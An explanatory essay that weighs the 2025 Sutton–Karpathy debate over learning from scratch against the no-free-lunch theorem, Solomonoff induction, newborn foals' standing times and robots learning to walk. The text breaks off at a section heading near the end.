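# Can one simple learning algorithm learn everything from scratch? The debate and the evidence from newborn animals

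## The question, and what "from scratch" can mean

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI), a program learns an ability from data without a programmer writing out the rules. People still build something into every such program before it learns, and researchers have disagreed for decades about how much to build in. Some hope for a single, fairly simple learning algorithm that starts with no knowledge of the world and learns everything from raw experience. They often cite animals as proof that such learning already exists in nature. Critics answer that animals are poor evidence, since a zebra foal runs soon after birth, with almost no time to learn how.

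### Sutton, Karpathy and the zebra

Two well-known computer scientists took up the argument in the autumn of 2025. One was Richard Sutton, who helped to found reinforcement learning, the method in which a program tries actions and keeps those that bring more reward. He won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. In September, in the *Richard Sutton* episode of his interview podcast, Dwarkesh Patel put to him the common view that training large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on human text gives them a good base for learning from experience later. Sutton disagreed. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, but gets no feedback in ordinary use on whether it said the right thing, because it has no goal to succeed or fail at. He wants machines that learn by trying things and seeing what works.

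Patel suggested that children, at least, start by imitating the people around them. Sutton flatly disagreed. He sees infants waving their hands and moving their eyes, "just trying things", and no one gives them the correct muscle movements to copy. He said psychologists have identified basic animal processes for prediction and for trial and error, but no basic process of imitation. He also doesn't think animals use supervised learning, in which every example comes with the correct response.

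Sutton accepts that people watch demonstrations and listen to teachers, but he denies that anyone can supply an animal's output, meaning the commands to its muscles. He repeated the point in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, saying that a pupil who hears that the capital of France is Paris must still find out alone which mouth movements produce the word.

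Sutton also told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence, with language "a small veneer on the surface". Patel countered with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of seal hunting in the Arctic, which takes a long chain of steps that no hunter could reason out alone and that each generation has to copy from its elders. Sutton accepted the account but still called such copying a small thing on top of trial-and-error learning and prediction.

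These answers draw on a two-page essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which derives a rule for AI research from 70 years of its history. In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, where programs also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, trained networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. In all four fields, Sutton finds that building in human knowledge helps at first and pleases the researcher, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from search and learning, which can use ever more computation. Since computation keeps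 getting cheaper, he concludes that designers should build in "only the meta-methods" by which a system finds things out, and leave out even basic notions such as space, objects and symmetry.

That essay takes its evidence from the history of a research field and doesn't discuss animals. Sutton told Patel that the lesson describes one period of history and won't necessarily hold for the next 70 years.

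On 1 October, Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, replied to Sutton in *Animals vs Ghosts*, a blog post about the interview (Karpathy, 2025). He agreed that animals do not do supervised learning and that human choices shape every stage of building a language model. But he had doubts about the alternative. Nobody has a clean algorithm that could be released into the world to learn from experience alone, and he asked whether one exists. People usually offer two examples to show that it does. One is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go without seeing any human games, but Karpathy thinks Go is too simple and closed a world to settle the question. The other is animals, and he responded with the example of the zebra.

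A newborn zebra, he wrote, can run about and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes (in a later interview, he said a few minutes). It could not do so if it started by twitching its muscles at random, as a reinforcement learning program does. He inferred that the foal's brain starts out with useful connection strengths, which evolution has somehow encoded in its DNA. He attributes much of what people call learning in animals to maturation, the change in ability that comes from growth of the body and brain without practice. He compares the rest to fine-tuning, a light adjustment of something that already works.

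Later that month, in the interview *Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy told Patel that the zebra's running is "baked in". He said of a single algorithm that learns everything, "I'm not sure that it exists". He was much surer that animals do not work that way, because they have an "outer loop" in which evolution selects over many generations, while each individual's learning forms an inner loop within its lifetime. He also said that animals do very little reinforcement learning, and that people use it for simple motor skills far more than for solving problems. The zebra example does not support these claims about reinforcement learning, because a foal's first run is a motor skill and tells us little about how an adult animal, or a person, comes to solve a problem.

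Patel objected that the genome is far too small to list a brain's connections, and suggested that evolution might supply a way of finding knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that the genome must carry some learning algorithms, but admitted that he had no idea how DNA encodes the rest.

Some of the boldest wording on the other side comes from Patel, who restated Sutton's view to Karpathy as animals being thrown into the world and making sense of everything without labels. Sutton's own later remarks are milder. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, he said that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge, that nature and nurture "should be friends", and that he takes inspiration from animals but doesn't treat them as a constraint. But he also said that "we learn to see and we learn to walk", and if he meant animals in general, the foal is a serious problem for that claim.

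Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to pursue the engineering side of his view. *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the lab hopes one day to build an agent that runs on 20 watts. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient", and says the company is betting on learning during operation instead of a single round of training on a fixed dataset.

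### What a learner starts with

A learner can be described by five ingredients. Its architecture is the fixed layout of its network, which determines which units can connect to which. Its learning rule is the procedure by which experience changes those connections. Its initial weights are the strengths of the connections before any learning. Its training signal, which may be an error or a reward, indicates which changes are improvements. Its data are the experience it learns from. The table lists these ingredients for a foal, a language model, and a game-playing program like AlphaZero.

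| | Foal | Language model | Game-playing program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Architecture** | Brain regions and pathways that grow under genetic control | A network that engineers laid out | A network and a search procedure that engineers laid out |
| **Learning rule** | The ways in which activity changes the connections between nerve cells | Small adjustments to the weights that reduce the error | Small adjustments that improve the choice of moves |
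| **Initial weights** | In dispute: useful from the start, or useless before learning | Random | Random |
| **Training signal** | Pain and pleasure, and probably errors of prediction | Error in predicting the next piece of text; later, reward on set tasks | Win or loss |
| **Data** | Whatever its senses deliver, much of it the result of its own movements | An enormous body of human writing | Games against itself, under rules that engineers supplied |

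Most of the disagreement over the zebra concerns one cell, the foal's initial weights. Karpathy thinks evolution filled it with something valuable. A follower of Sutton can leave it nearly empty, but only by relying on design elsewhere in the column. The agent Sutton described to Patel has four parts: a policy that chooses actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component that works out the present situation, and a model of what each action will lead to. The agent learns the contents of all four parts, but the division into four is given. It also needs a built-in reward, because without one an animal would have nothing from which to learn that pain is bad. Sutton said an animal's reward would be to avoid pain and acquire pleasure, perhaps with a further reward for understanding its surroundings better.

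Before pre-training, the long first phase of learning from a large body of data, the language model in the table has random weights and produces gibberish. It learns everything it later does with language, in the case of Meta's Llama 3 from what Patel put at some 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Sutton objects to where the data come from and to the lack of a goal, not to how much the model starts with. The question of a head start arises only when reinforcement learning follows pre-training. Karpathy regards the head start that pre-training gives as a crude substitute for evolution.

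The game-playing program also has an advantage, because its engineers gave it the exact rules. It can calculate where a move leads before making it, whereas a foal is given no such rules for moving its legs. Sutton conceded to Sequoia Capital that in games and in mathematics "we know the model", and he does not think that his field has yet shown a system that learns its own model of the world and then plans with it.

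### Useless at the start, or blank at the start

People in this debate use "from scratch" to mean different things. When Karpathy writes that AlphaZero learned Go from scratch, he means without human supervision. When he denies that the zebra learned to run from scratch, he adds "tabula rasa", the old philosophical name for a blank slate, which is a learner with no built-in knowledge or bias of any kind. A third meaning is the most useful. A system learns from scratch if its outputs start out useless and become useful only through learning. This is a much weaker condition than being a blank slate.

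A network can learn from scratch without starting out blank. A convolutional network, the standard design for recognising images over much of the past decade, starts with random weights and cannot tell a cat from a bus. But its layout makes it look for patterns among neighbouring pixels and treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the picture. An engineer built in those assumptions because they hold for photographs. They are an example of an inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner favour some explanations over others before it has seen any data. Even in *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton notes with approval that modern vision networks use only convolution and certain invariances.

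The same can hold for a brain. Suppose that some region produces only noise at first and contributes nothing to survival. The genome may still have specified the region's layout in great detail, along with its learning rule, its inputs and the signals that train it, and it may have specified different rules for different parts. The region would still learn from scratch, so a long list of genes that shape the brain does not refute learning from scratch. To refute it, we would need to find useful output that comes before the relevant learning, which is why the foal is interesting. But the foal is evidence only about whatever part of its brain drives its legs, since other parts could start out useless.

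An ability is "innate" if the animal has it without learning it from experience of the thing the ability concerns. An innate ability may appear long after birth, as a beard does. Early appearance does not prove that an ability is innate, because animals move and sense before they are born and may learn from doing so.

Precocial animals, such as foals and chicks, can move about and sense well from birth or hatching. Altricial animals, such as rat pups and human babies, start life helpless. In the 2025 exchange, Sutton spoke of human infants and squirrels, which are altricial and have a long helpless period in which they might learn these abilities. Karpathy chose a precocial animal, which has hardly any time to learn them. Neither choice is representative of animals in general, and a helpless newborn may be learning, maturing, or both.

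Human infants may mislead us about how much animals learn. According to a research summary from Harvard's Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology, genetically guided development supplies most of the knowledge an animal needs for daily survival. Everything feels learned, it suggests, partly because human infants finish building their nervous systems after birth, where we can watch, while many other species are born ready. Talk of "learning from scratch" in modern AI adds to the impression. The explanation is plausible, but it assumes that what we see in infants is mostly construction of the nervous system rather than learning, which Sutton would dispute.

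### Three claims that people run together

The hope for one simple algorithm rests on three claims. The possibility claim is that a single algorithm could learn anything, given enough data. The biological claim is that animals learn this way. The engineering claim is that using such an algorithm is the best way to build AI. An argument can refute one of these claims without refuting the others.

The zebra bears directly on the biological claim. Zador (2019) rejects that claim in general terms in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, arguing that most animal behaviour comes from brain wiring encoded in the genome and that clever learning algorithms of any kind account for little of it. If he and Karpathy are right, supporters of the possibility claim lose one of their two favourite demonstrations. That weakens their case, but a machine could still learn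 everything from scratch even if no animal does.

Even if Sutton is right about animals, that would not establish the possibility claim either, because the claim is about learning anything, and no animal has ever had to learn that much. Squirrels might learn all they know from scratch with an algorithm that works for branches, nuts and predators but fails at almost everything else.

The engineering claim depends even less on biology. If animals turn out to have many innate skills, Sutton can repeat that they were only an inspiration, and the history in *The Bitter Lesson* still holds. If they turn out to learn everything from scratch, AI builders might still do better with another method, because they have different resources. Karpathy makes this argument, noting that the industry cannot rerun evolution but does have a huge supply of internet documents.

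A method can also be possible in principle but need too much computation to be practical. Karpathy told Patel about Universe, an early OpenAI project where he worked on an agent meant to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that presses keys at random almost never earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from, however much computation it uses. Developers now train such agents on top of language models, which already represent a great deal about what is on the screen. His example is evidence against starting from random behaviour with rare rewards, but it is weaker evidence against Sutton's fuller design, which also learns from every failed prediction.

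The engineering claim could be true even if the possibility claim were false. Sutton and Javed hold the "big world hypothesis", that the world is so much more complex than any agent that no agent can learn all of it, and each must keep adjusting to the part it meets. This is why they want machines that never stop learning. They also do not want every machine to start from scratch. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that once intelligent robots exist, people will copy a trained one and let the copy keep learning.

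## What mathematics says about a general-purpose learner

Whether a single algorithm could learn anything given enough data (the possibility claim) is partly a mathematical question. People who reject the claim often cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. The theorem refutes the claim if "anything" covers every logically possible problem, but has much less force if it covers only the problems that come up in our world. The theorem also doesn't address how long the learning would take.

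### The no-free-lunch theorem

A learner can get its training examples right by memorising them, so Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, counted only errors on cases outside the training data. He proved that, loosely speaking, for any two learning algorithms, each has the lower error on as many possible problems as the other. On yes-or-no questions, every algorithm therefore answers 50% correctly on average over all possible problems, the same as random guessing.

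A case with two binary inputs is small enough to prove in full. The inputs have four possible combinations (00, 01, 10 and 11), and each can have the answer yes or no, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible functions. Suppose a learner sees the answers for the first three combinations and has to predict the answer for the fourth. The table shows the functions that remain if the first three answers are no, yes and yes.

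| Input | Answer seen | "At least one input is 1" | "Exactly one input is 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | no | no | no |
| 01 | yes | yes | yes |
| 10 | yes | yes | yes |
| 11 | not seen | yes | no |

Both functions fit everything the learner has seen, but they disagree about 11. Whatever the learner answers will be right for one and wrong for the other. The same happens with each of the eight possible sets of answers for the first three inputs, because each set fits exactly two functions, which differ only on the fourth input. So over all 16 functions, every learner is right eight times and wrong eight times.

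The same result holds for larger problems. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give an example in which a learner predicts whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three binary inputs: its temperature, colour and smell. There are eight kinds of bowl, and so 256 possible functions from kind to tastiness. After the learner has seen six kinds, four functions still fit the data. Whatever it predicts for the two unseen kinds, it gets both right under one of these functions, one right under two, and neither right under the last.

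Researchers often choose between learning methods by cross-validation, in which they train each method on part of the data and keep the one that best predicts the rest. Wolpert's theorem implies that always keeping the method that predicts worst would work just as well, averaged over all possible problems.

### The assumption that all functions are equally likely

The proof works because it counts the two surviving functions equally. This seemingly neutral choice amounts to assuming that the examples seen so far carry no information about the next one. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that someone who made this assumption about the colour of the sky would think green just as likely as blue tomorrow, even after a thousand years of blue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree with earlier critics that nobody could learn anything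 in a world where the assumption held. All algorithms would therefore do equally badly there.

Wolpert answers this criticism in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020). He writes that he never meant to recommend the assumption that all problems are equally likely, and uses it only as a tool for comparing algorithms. In his account, the mathematics shows that an algorithm does well to the extent that it is "aligned" with the problems it meets. Knowing only that real problems are not all equally likely does not help anyone choose an algorithm, because an uneven distribution could favour any of them. We would also have to know which problems are common.

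Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the burden is on Wolpert to justify treating all problems equally, and that he hasn't. But they accept a weaker theorem that needs no assumption about probabilities. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. In the two-bit case, a learner that answers "no" for 11 fails if the true function is "at least one input is 1", while a learner that always assumes that function succeeds. Nobody disputes this version, and it refutes the strictest form of the possibility claim, so a defender has to say something about what the world is like.

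### One bias for every problem

People usually argue that the world is full of regularities, and that simple ones are more common than complicated ones. Zador illustrates the idea with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people expect 10 next, but a polynomial with five free coefficients can pass through all four numbers and then go on to 42, or to any other number. We reject 42 because the rule that produces it is needlessly complicated. If simple rules are more common, a learner with a bias toward simple rules might do well on sounds, pictures and the movements of its own legs, without a separate bias for each.

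Ray Solomonoff turned this idea into a theory of prediction in 1964. It treats all data as a string of 0s and 1s, and every computer program that could print such a string as a hypothesis about where the data came from. A program L bits long gets the weight 2⁻ᴸ, so a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit program about one in a million. To predict the next bit, the method discards every program whose output disagrees with the data so far. It then adds up the weights of the remaining programs that print 1 next, does the same for 0, and compares the totals.

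A short proof shows that this works. Suppose the data come from a program K bits long, and the predictor always picks the bit with more weight behind it. Each time it is wrong, programs holding at least half of the remaining weight were also wrong, and they drop out. The total weight starts at 1 or less and never falls below 2⁻ᴷ, because the true program never drops out. It can therefore halve at most K times, so the predictor makes at most K mistakes, however long the data go on. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives a closely related bound. If p is the probability the predictor gives to the bit that actually comes next, the sum of 1 − p over all time is at most K ln 2, or about 693 for a program of 1,000 bits.

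Both bounds grow with the length of the true program. A string of coin tosses has no description much shorter than itself, so the bounds allow a mistake on nearly every bit, as we would expect from the no-free-lunch theorem. Prior knowledge also makes a large difference. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a sequence that repeats one complicated image, which needs a program of about a million bits, so the bound for the whole sequence is very large. But once the predictor has seen the image, a very short program ("copy that again") accounts for everything that follows, and the predictor makes hardly any more errors. An animal born with relevant knowledge would start with a similar advantage.

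No machine can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, because it would have to determine whether each possible program will ever print the data seen so far. Some programs run forever without printing that data, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify all the programs that never finish. Rathmanner and Hutter regard the method as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate, much as chess programs approximate a search through every possible game.

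It also isn't clear that this is one bias rather than many, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, describes languages in which the program that prints ten 0s and then endless 1s is shorter than the program that prints 0s forever. A predictor using such a language could see ten 0s and expect a 1. Defenders answer that predictions based on different languages converge as the data accumulate, and that computable approximations to the method exist. Neth argues that they can't rely on both answers, because the computable approximations don't always converge. Even where convergence is certain, it may come too late to help a newborn animal.

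Lattimore and Hutter proved that if simple problems are more likely in Solomonoff's sense, some algorithm will beat chance on average, though they call this result "extremely weak". They proved a much stronger result for an algorithm that chooses the simplest function consistent with its examples, provided that the examples are varied. Suppose the inputs are all 16 strings of four bits, and the right answer is just the first bit. If the learner sees only the eight strings that begin with 0, the simplest function that fits is "always 0", and it gets the eight that begin with 1 wrong. With a random half of the strings, it would probably find the true rule. So an animal with the right bias toward simplicity can still learn the wrong rule if its early experience is too narrow.

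Wolpert responds that this line of work assumes a particular distribution of problems, one that favours short programs, and then finds that some algorithms suit that distribution better than others. He regards this as fully consistent with his theorem, and he is right about the logic. The two sides disagree about whether the world's problems are mostly simple in the relevant sense, rather than about any proof.

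### Evidence from real data and real networks

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tried to answer that question with experiments in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Nobody can compute it exactly, but compressing the data gives an upper bound.

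If the labels in a dataset were as random as the no-free-lunch theorem assumes, no method could compress them much. To test this, researchers trained networks on tables of data from many domains and on two standard collections of small images, then used the trained networks to compress the labels. For most of the tables, the compressed labels took far less space than a direct listing, even counting the size of the network. The researchers could also reject, with extremely high confidence, the hypothesis that the image labels were random.

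Next they tested whether a network built for one kind of problem can work on another. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertisement clicks and airline delays, turned each row into a picture by making every entry a pixel, and trained a convolutional network on the pictures. Neighbouring pixels were unrelated, so the assumptions built into the network were wrong for the task, but it still predicted well on new rows. The researchers also calculated how well the network should do based only on the simplicity of its solutions, and this accounted for most of its performance.

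The researchers tested language models on number sequences generated by short arithmetic formulas. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on as i counts up from zero. The probability that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula got longer, and the largest version showed this pattern more strongly than much smaller ones. GPT-3 could have learned this preference from the human writing it was trained on, so the researchers ran a simpler version of the test on GPT-2, an earlier model, with random weights and no training. It too produced simple repeating strings of ten symbols far more often than complicated ones.

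The GPT-2 result is the most relevant to learning from scratch. The network's outputs were useless, but its design alone made some patterns more likely than others, so it was not a blank slate. However, these patterns were little more than repetitions, much simpler than the regularities of a landscape or a moving body. The tables have a different weakness as evidence. People tend to collect and publish data in which they expect to find a pattern, so these datasets may be easier than a random sample of the world's problems.

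Goldblum and colleagues also tested the common belief that small datasets call for small, constrained models and large ones for flexible models. They combined the outputs of GoogLeNet, a fairly small image network that does well on little data, and a larger transformer that does better on a lot of it, with a penalty for departing from GoogLeNet unless the data required it. The combination did well on both small and large datasets, which supports their recommendation to allow a learner almost any solution but nudge it towards simple ones. They concede that today's transformers fall short of this ideal, because a transformer does a limited amount of computation on each input and so cannot carry out many programs that are short but slow to run.

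Together, the experiments make it hard to use the no-free-lunch theorem against a broadly useful learner, because they clearly show that one network can handle many unrelated problems. They don't show that it can learn to do so quickly. To judge that, we need to count the examples it learns from.

### What a prior saves in data

Suppose a learner must answer yes or no about things described by 20 features, each present or absent, which gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible descriptions. The learner has a list H of candidate rules, one of which is true. It sees m random examples and picks any rule that fits them all. We want that rule to have an error rate of at most ε on further random examples, and we accept a probability δ that it won't.

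Call a rule bad if its error rate is above ε. The chance that a given bad rule fits one random example is less than 1 − ε, and the chance that it fits all m of them is less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than exp(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, where |H| is the number of rules on the list, so the chance that even one of them survives is at most |H| exp(−εm). This is no greater than δ as long as

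m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With ε and δ both at 0.01, suppose first that the learner considers only conjunctions, which are rules such as "yes if features 3 and 7 are present and feature 12 is absent". A conjunction can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so there are 3²⁰ possible rules, or about 3.5 billion. The natural logarithm of 3²⁰ is only about 22, so by the formula the learner can pick a good rule after about 2,660 examples, which is about 0.25% of the possible descriptions.

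A learner that considers every possible function of the 20 features has 2 to the power of 1,048,576 to choose from, and the formula then gives about 73 million examples. That is about 70 times the number of possible descriptions, so the guarantee is worthless.

The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, and fewer might be enough. In this case, however, the no-free-lunch argument shows that the learner cannot manage with many fewer. If all functions are equally likely, it gets half of the unseen descriptions wrong, so to reach 1% error it must already have seen 98% of all descriptions. Because examples are drawn at random and many repeat, this takes about 4.1 million examples on average. The learner is then memorising rather than generalising. Assuming that the rule is a conjunction reduces the number of examples needed from millions to a few thousand.

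That assumption may be false. If the true rule is "yes if exactly one of features 3 and 7 is present", no conjunction matches it, so a learner restricted to conjunctions will never find it. A simplicity bias is less restrictive, because it gives complicated rules a low weight instead of excluding them. The calculation is nearly the same, except that L ln 2 replaces ln|H| for a rule that takes L bits to describe. At an error rate of 1%, each extra bit adds about 69 examples to the number that guarantees success. Anything that shortens the description of the right rule, whether it comes from earlier learning or from evolution, reduces that number at the same rate.

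### Learnable in principle, and learnable in time

A problem is learnable in principle if some learner would eventually solve it with unlimited data and computation. Given both, Solomonoff's predictor would eventually learn any pattern that a program can generate. An animal has a much harder task because it must learn from the data its senses collect, with the brain it has, quickly enough to survive.

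Zador considers whether children might rely on some powerful, undiscovered algorithm for learning from raw sensory data. He says that no known principle rules such an algorithm out, and adds in brackets that by the no-free-lunch theorem "no completely general-purpose learning algorithm can exist", since every learner will do badly on some distribution of data. This is correct as a statement of the weaker theorem, but it doesn't count against the algorithm he is discussing, because the distributions on which that algorithm fails may never occur in a child's life.

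He then says that every learning model must restrict the class of functions it can learn. This is too strong in principle, since Solomonoff's method excludes nothing that a program can compute. But it is nearly true when time is limited, because a rule with so low a weight that an animal would need a century of examples to find it is effectively excluded.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a set of assumptions suited to the problem. This further weakens the theorem as an argument against a single algorithm, because the theorem applies to the algorithm and its assumptions together. It doesn't rule out one algorithm that can learn everything if something else supplies suitable assumptions each time. In an animal, evolution could supply them. A brain might then use a single learning algorithm for everything and still depend heavily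 on what it inherits.

Zador's stronger argument is about time and doesn't depend on the theorem. He notes that many animals function well within a million seconds of birth (about 12 days), or even a hundred thousand (a little over a day), and that a colt can walk within hours. He suspects that even the cleverest algorithm couldn't learn this quickly from unlabelled data.

If an animal received one yes-or-no answer every second for an hour, the 3,600 answers could distinguish at most 2³⁶⁰⁰ rules. That is too few to pin down an arbitrary function of 12 binary features, which has 4,096 entries to fill in. A newborn that began with no bias could not learn much this way. But an animal's eyes, ears and muscles deliver far more than one bit a second, as Zador accepts, and walking is nothing like an arbitrary function. Whether an hour is enough to learn to walk depends on how much useful information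 the animal gets and how short a description of walking can be, given the animal's body, reflexes and brain wiring.

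## What newborn animals can do, and whether they had time to learn it

People usually present the argument from precocial animals as a single picture, such as a zebra foal running beside its mother. It rests on four premises:

1. The newborn performs a complex skill.
2. It has had too little time since birth to learn that skill.
3. It did not learn the skill before birth.
4. What holds for this skill holds for the rest of the animal's intelligence.

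Together, the first three premises would show that animals have at least one skill they did not learn, which would refute the claim that they learn everything from scratch. The conclusion that animals learn rather little also requires the fourth. Later sections cover premise 3, which depends on what happens in the womb, and premise 4, which depends on how one part of the brain differs from another. Premises 1 and 2 concern the first hours after birth, which observers can time.

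### How soon newborns stand, walk and run

Costelloe (2012), in *Perinatal behavior of a wild Grevy's zebra (Equus grevyi) mare and foal*, timed a wild foal that first tried to stand within 5 minutes of birth, stood at about 10 minutes, and could walk steadily within 40. These times fit Karpathy's "few dozen minutes" well, at least for walking, but they come from only one foal.

Several other hoofed animals are about as quick. *Understanding Behavioural Development of Calves in Natural Settings to Inform Calf Management* collects times for bison, reindeer, water buffalo and dairy calves. Horses seem to be slower and to vary more. Their figures in the table come from three sources. *Does the Reproductive Technique Affect Neonatal Health Parameters in Foals?* compares foals conceived in different ways. *Neonatal Handling Affects Durably Bonding and Social Development* includes a group of foals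 left undisturbed after birth. *The Apgar Score in Foals* (Cingottini, Bulgarella and colleagues, 2026) reviews the records of 144 Standardbred foals at one Italian breeding farm. All times are in minutes after birth.

| Newborn | First tries to stand | Stands |
|---|---|---|
| Grevy's zebra (one wild foal) | within 5 | about 10 |
| Plains bison (wild) | about 3 | 11 on average |
| Reindeer | 5–29 | 10–40 |
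| Water buffalo | 10 | within 50 |
| Dairy calves (born indoors) | 17 on average | 37 or 58 on average, depending on the study |
| Horse foals (three methods of conception) | – | 33–40 on average |
| Horse foals (undisturbed) | – | 16–111 |
| Horse foals (Standardbreds) | – | median 78 |

About a fifth of the Standardbreds needed more than two hours. Breed, footing, or how strictly the observers defined standing might explain the large differences among the horses. The zebra is near the fast end of the range. An argument that works for a foal with 10 minutes of experience may be weaker for one with two hours.

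The evidence on running is weaker. Aerts, Mielke and colleagues (2023), in *Early Development of Locomotion in the Term Piglet Model*, say that wildebeest calves gallop with the herd within minutes of birth, but their study is about pigs and mentions this only in passing. Rogers and Dittmer (2019), in *Does Juvenile Play Programme the Equine Musculoskeletal System?*, review research on young horses and report that foals move in a "reasonably coordinated" way within the first few hours. Within three days, a foal at pasture covers about 7 km a day.

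Foals also practise running a great deal. According to Rogers and Dittmer, foals spend about 1% of their first four weeks cantering or in vigorous play, or roughly 16 minutes a day. This adds up to more than seven hours, at about one and a half strides a second. A foal galloping alone does so in bursts of about 11 seconds, often in tight circles with sudden starts and stops. Rogers and Dittmer think that such play mainly prepares the bones for later loads, but that it also helps develop the skill of moving. Either way, a month-old foal has had plenty of time to learn to gallop well, so Premise 2 is plausible only for what foals do in their first hour or so.

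Premise 1 also includes the claim that the skill is complex. Walking is complex because, as Aerts and colleagues point out, an animal has to push itself forward while controlling its balance and posture. A foal that follows its mother also has to pick her out from her surroundings and steer towards her. The undisturbed foals in the handling study got up, walked, found the udder and looked towards their mothers within the first few hours.

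Still, these newborns stand and walk poorly at first. *Why Baby Animals Can Walk So Much Sooner Than Human Infants*, Nemo's article for *Discover* magazine, quotes the animal biologist Sarah Reed as saying that such animals are "still pretty awkward" for the first 24 to 48 hours. They wobble, fall hard, and sometimes bend their legs in alarming ways. So premise 1 is true only of a rough ability to stand and walk.

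Newborns this clumsy could still be learning. A foal that gradually stops falling may have improved through practice, but its muscles and nerves are also recovering from birth and still developing, which might produce the same improvement. Karpathy's view allows for both, since he thinks animals fine-tune something that already works. To test premise 2, we need to know whether the whole skill, including the rough first version, could come from learning after birth.

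### Whether the mother could teach it

A young animal might learn from its mother or from its own practice. Teaching is a poor explanation of walking because, as Sutton says, nobody can give another animal the commands for its muscles. Teaching is more plausible for skills that appear later, when the young have had time to watch.

Zador describes an experiment that tested whether deer mice learn to dig by copying the mother who raises them. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in the length and complexity of their tunnels. Experimenters gave the young of one species to foster mothers of another. The fostered mice built burrows like those of their biological parents rather than their foster mothers'.

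The result rules out the foster mother as the source of the difference between the species, but not practice, because a mouse that digs a burrow is no longer a newborn and may have improved by trial and error. Sutton could easily accept the experiment, since he already denies that imitation is a basic process in animals, but he would have to explain why mice with the same upbringing dig different burrows.

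The two species might have different bodies, which make different kinds of digging easier. Or they might inherit different rewards, so one species stops at a short tunnel and the other keeps going, with each learning the movements from scratch. Zador counts the burrows as evidence of "behavior programs already present at birth". The fostering result supports the weaker conclusion that the mice inherit something that shapes the burrow, which could be the digging movements or a preference for a particular result.

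### Robots that learned to walk in an hour or less

That leaves the possibility that a newborn foal learns to walk by practice. Karpathy thinks a foal starting with random movements "wouldn't get very far at all". Engineers have tried something similar with four-legged robots.

For a long time, their results supported him. *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) lists earlier projects that needed enormous amounts of experience. One program for controlling a walking robot trained for 1.2 billion simulated time steps, or about four and a half months of movement. A robot hand that learned to solve a Rubik's cube needed 13,000 years of simulated experience. A foal that learned at anything like these rates would starve long before it could stand.

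Smith and colleagues then trained a real robot, the A1, to walk in 20 minutes. The A1 is a commercial machine with 12 motors, three in each leg. Twenty times a second, the program read the robot's joint angles, tilt, speed and foot contacts, and sent each motor a target angle. For the first 1,000 rounds, or about a minute, the target angles were random.

From then on, the program adjusted two networks after every action. The actor network chose the movements, and the critic network estimated how much reward would follow from a given movement in a given situation. The program first adjusted the critic 20 times, using stored records of what the robot had done so far, and then adjusted the actor towards movements with high estimated reward.

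On flat ground, the robot began by shuffling and edging backwards. After 5 minutes it could inch forward unsteadily. After 10 it took fairly large steps but couldn't keep its balance, and after 15 it walked more cautiously and stayed upright. It learned to walk in all four runs, each time in fewer than 20,000 time steps, or about 17 minutes of movement. It learned about as quickly on a memory-foam mattress, a lawn, a slightly sloping trail and a layer of bark about a foot deep. In the bark, its random early movements dug it in, so it had to learn to kick its way forward.

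The speed came largely from learning more from each experience. Most programs of this kind adjust the critic once per step. In simulation, Smith and colleagues found that adjusting it 20 times per step reduced the number of steps needed, and that standard techniques for preventing overfitting reduced it further. An animal might also learn a lot from a few falls if its brain made good use of each one, so the slowness of older programs doesn't show that foals walk too soon after birth to have learned how.

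In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) gave the same model of robot a harder task. It started on its back and had to roll over, stand up and walk. It learned without a simulator, demonstrations or a separate routine for getting up. It rolled onto its feet within the first 5 minutes, learned to stand about 20 minutes later, and was walking with a bounding gait after roughly an hour. The researchers then repeatedly knocked it over with a pole. Within another 10 minutes, it could withstand light pushes and quickly get back on its feet after hard ones.

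This robot learns a model of its world, a network that predicts what will follow from each action, and then does most of its trial and error inside that model. Its program has the same four parts as the agent Sutton described to Patel. Sutton thinks his field has yet to show planning with a learned model, and this robot comes close to it, on a small scale and for a single task. In the same experiment, a more conventional program without such a model learned to roll over but never stood or walked.

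### What the engineers supplied

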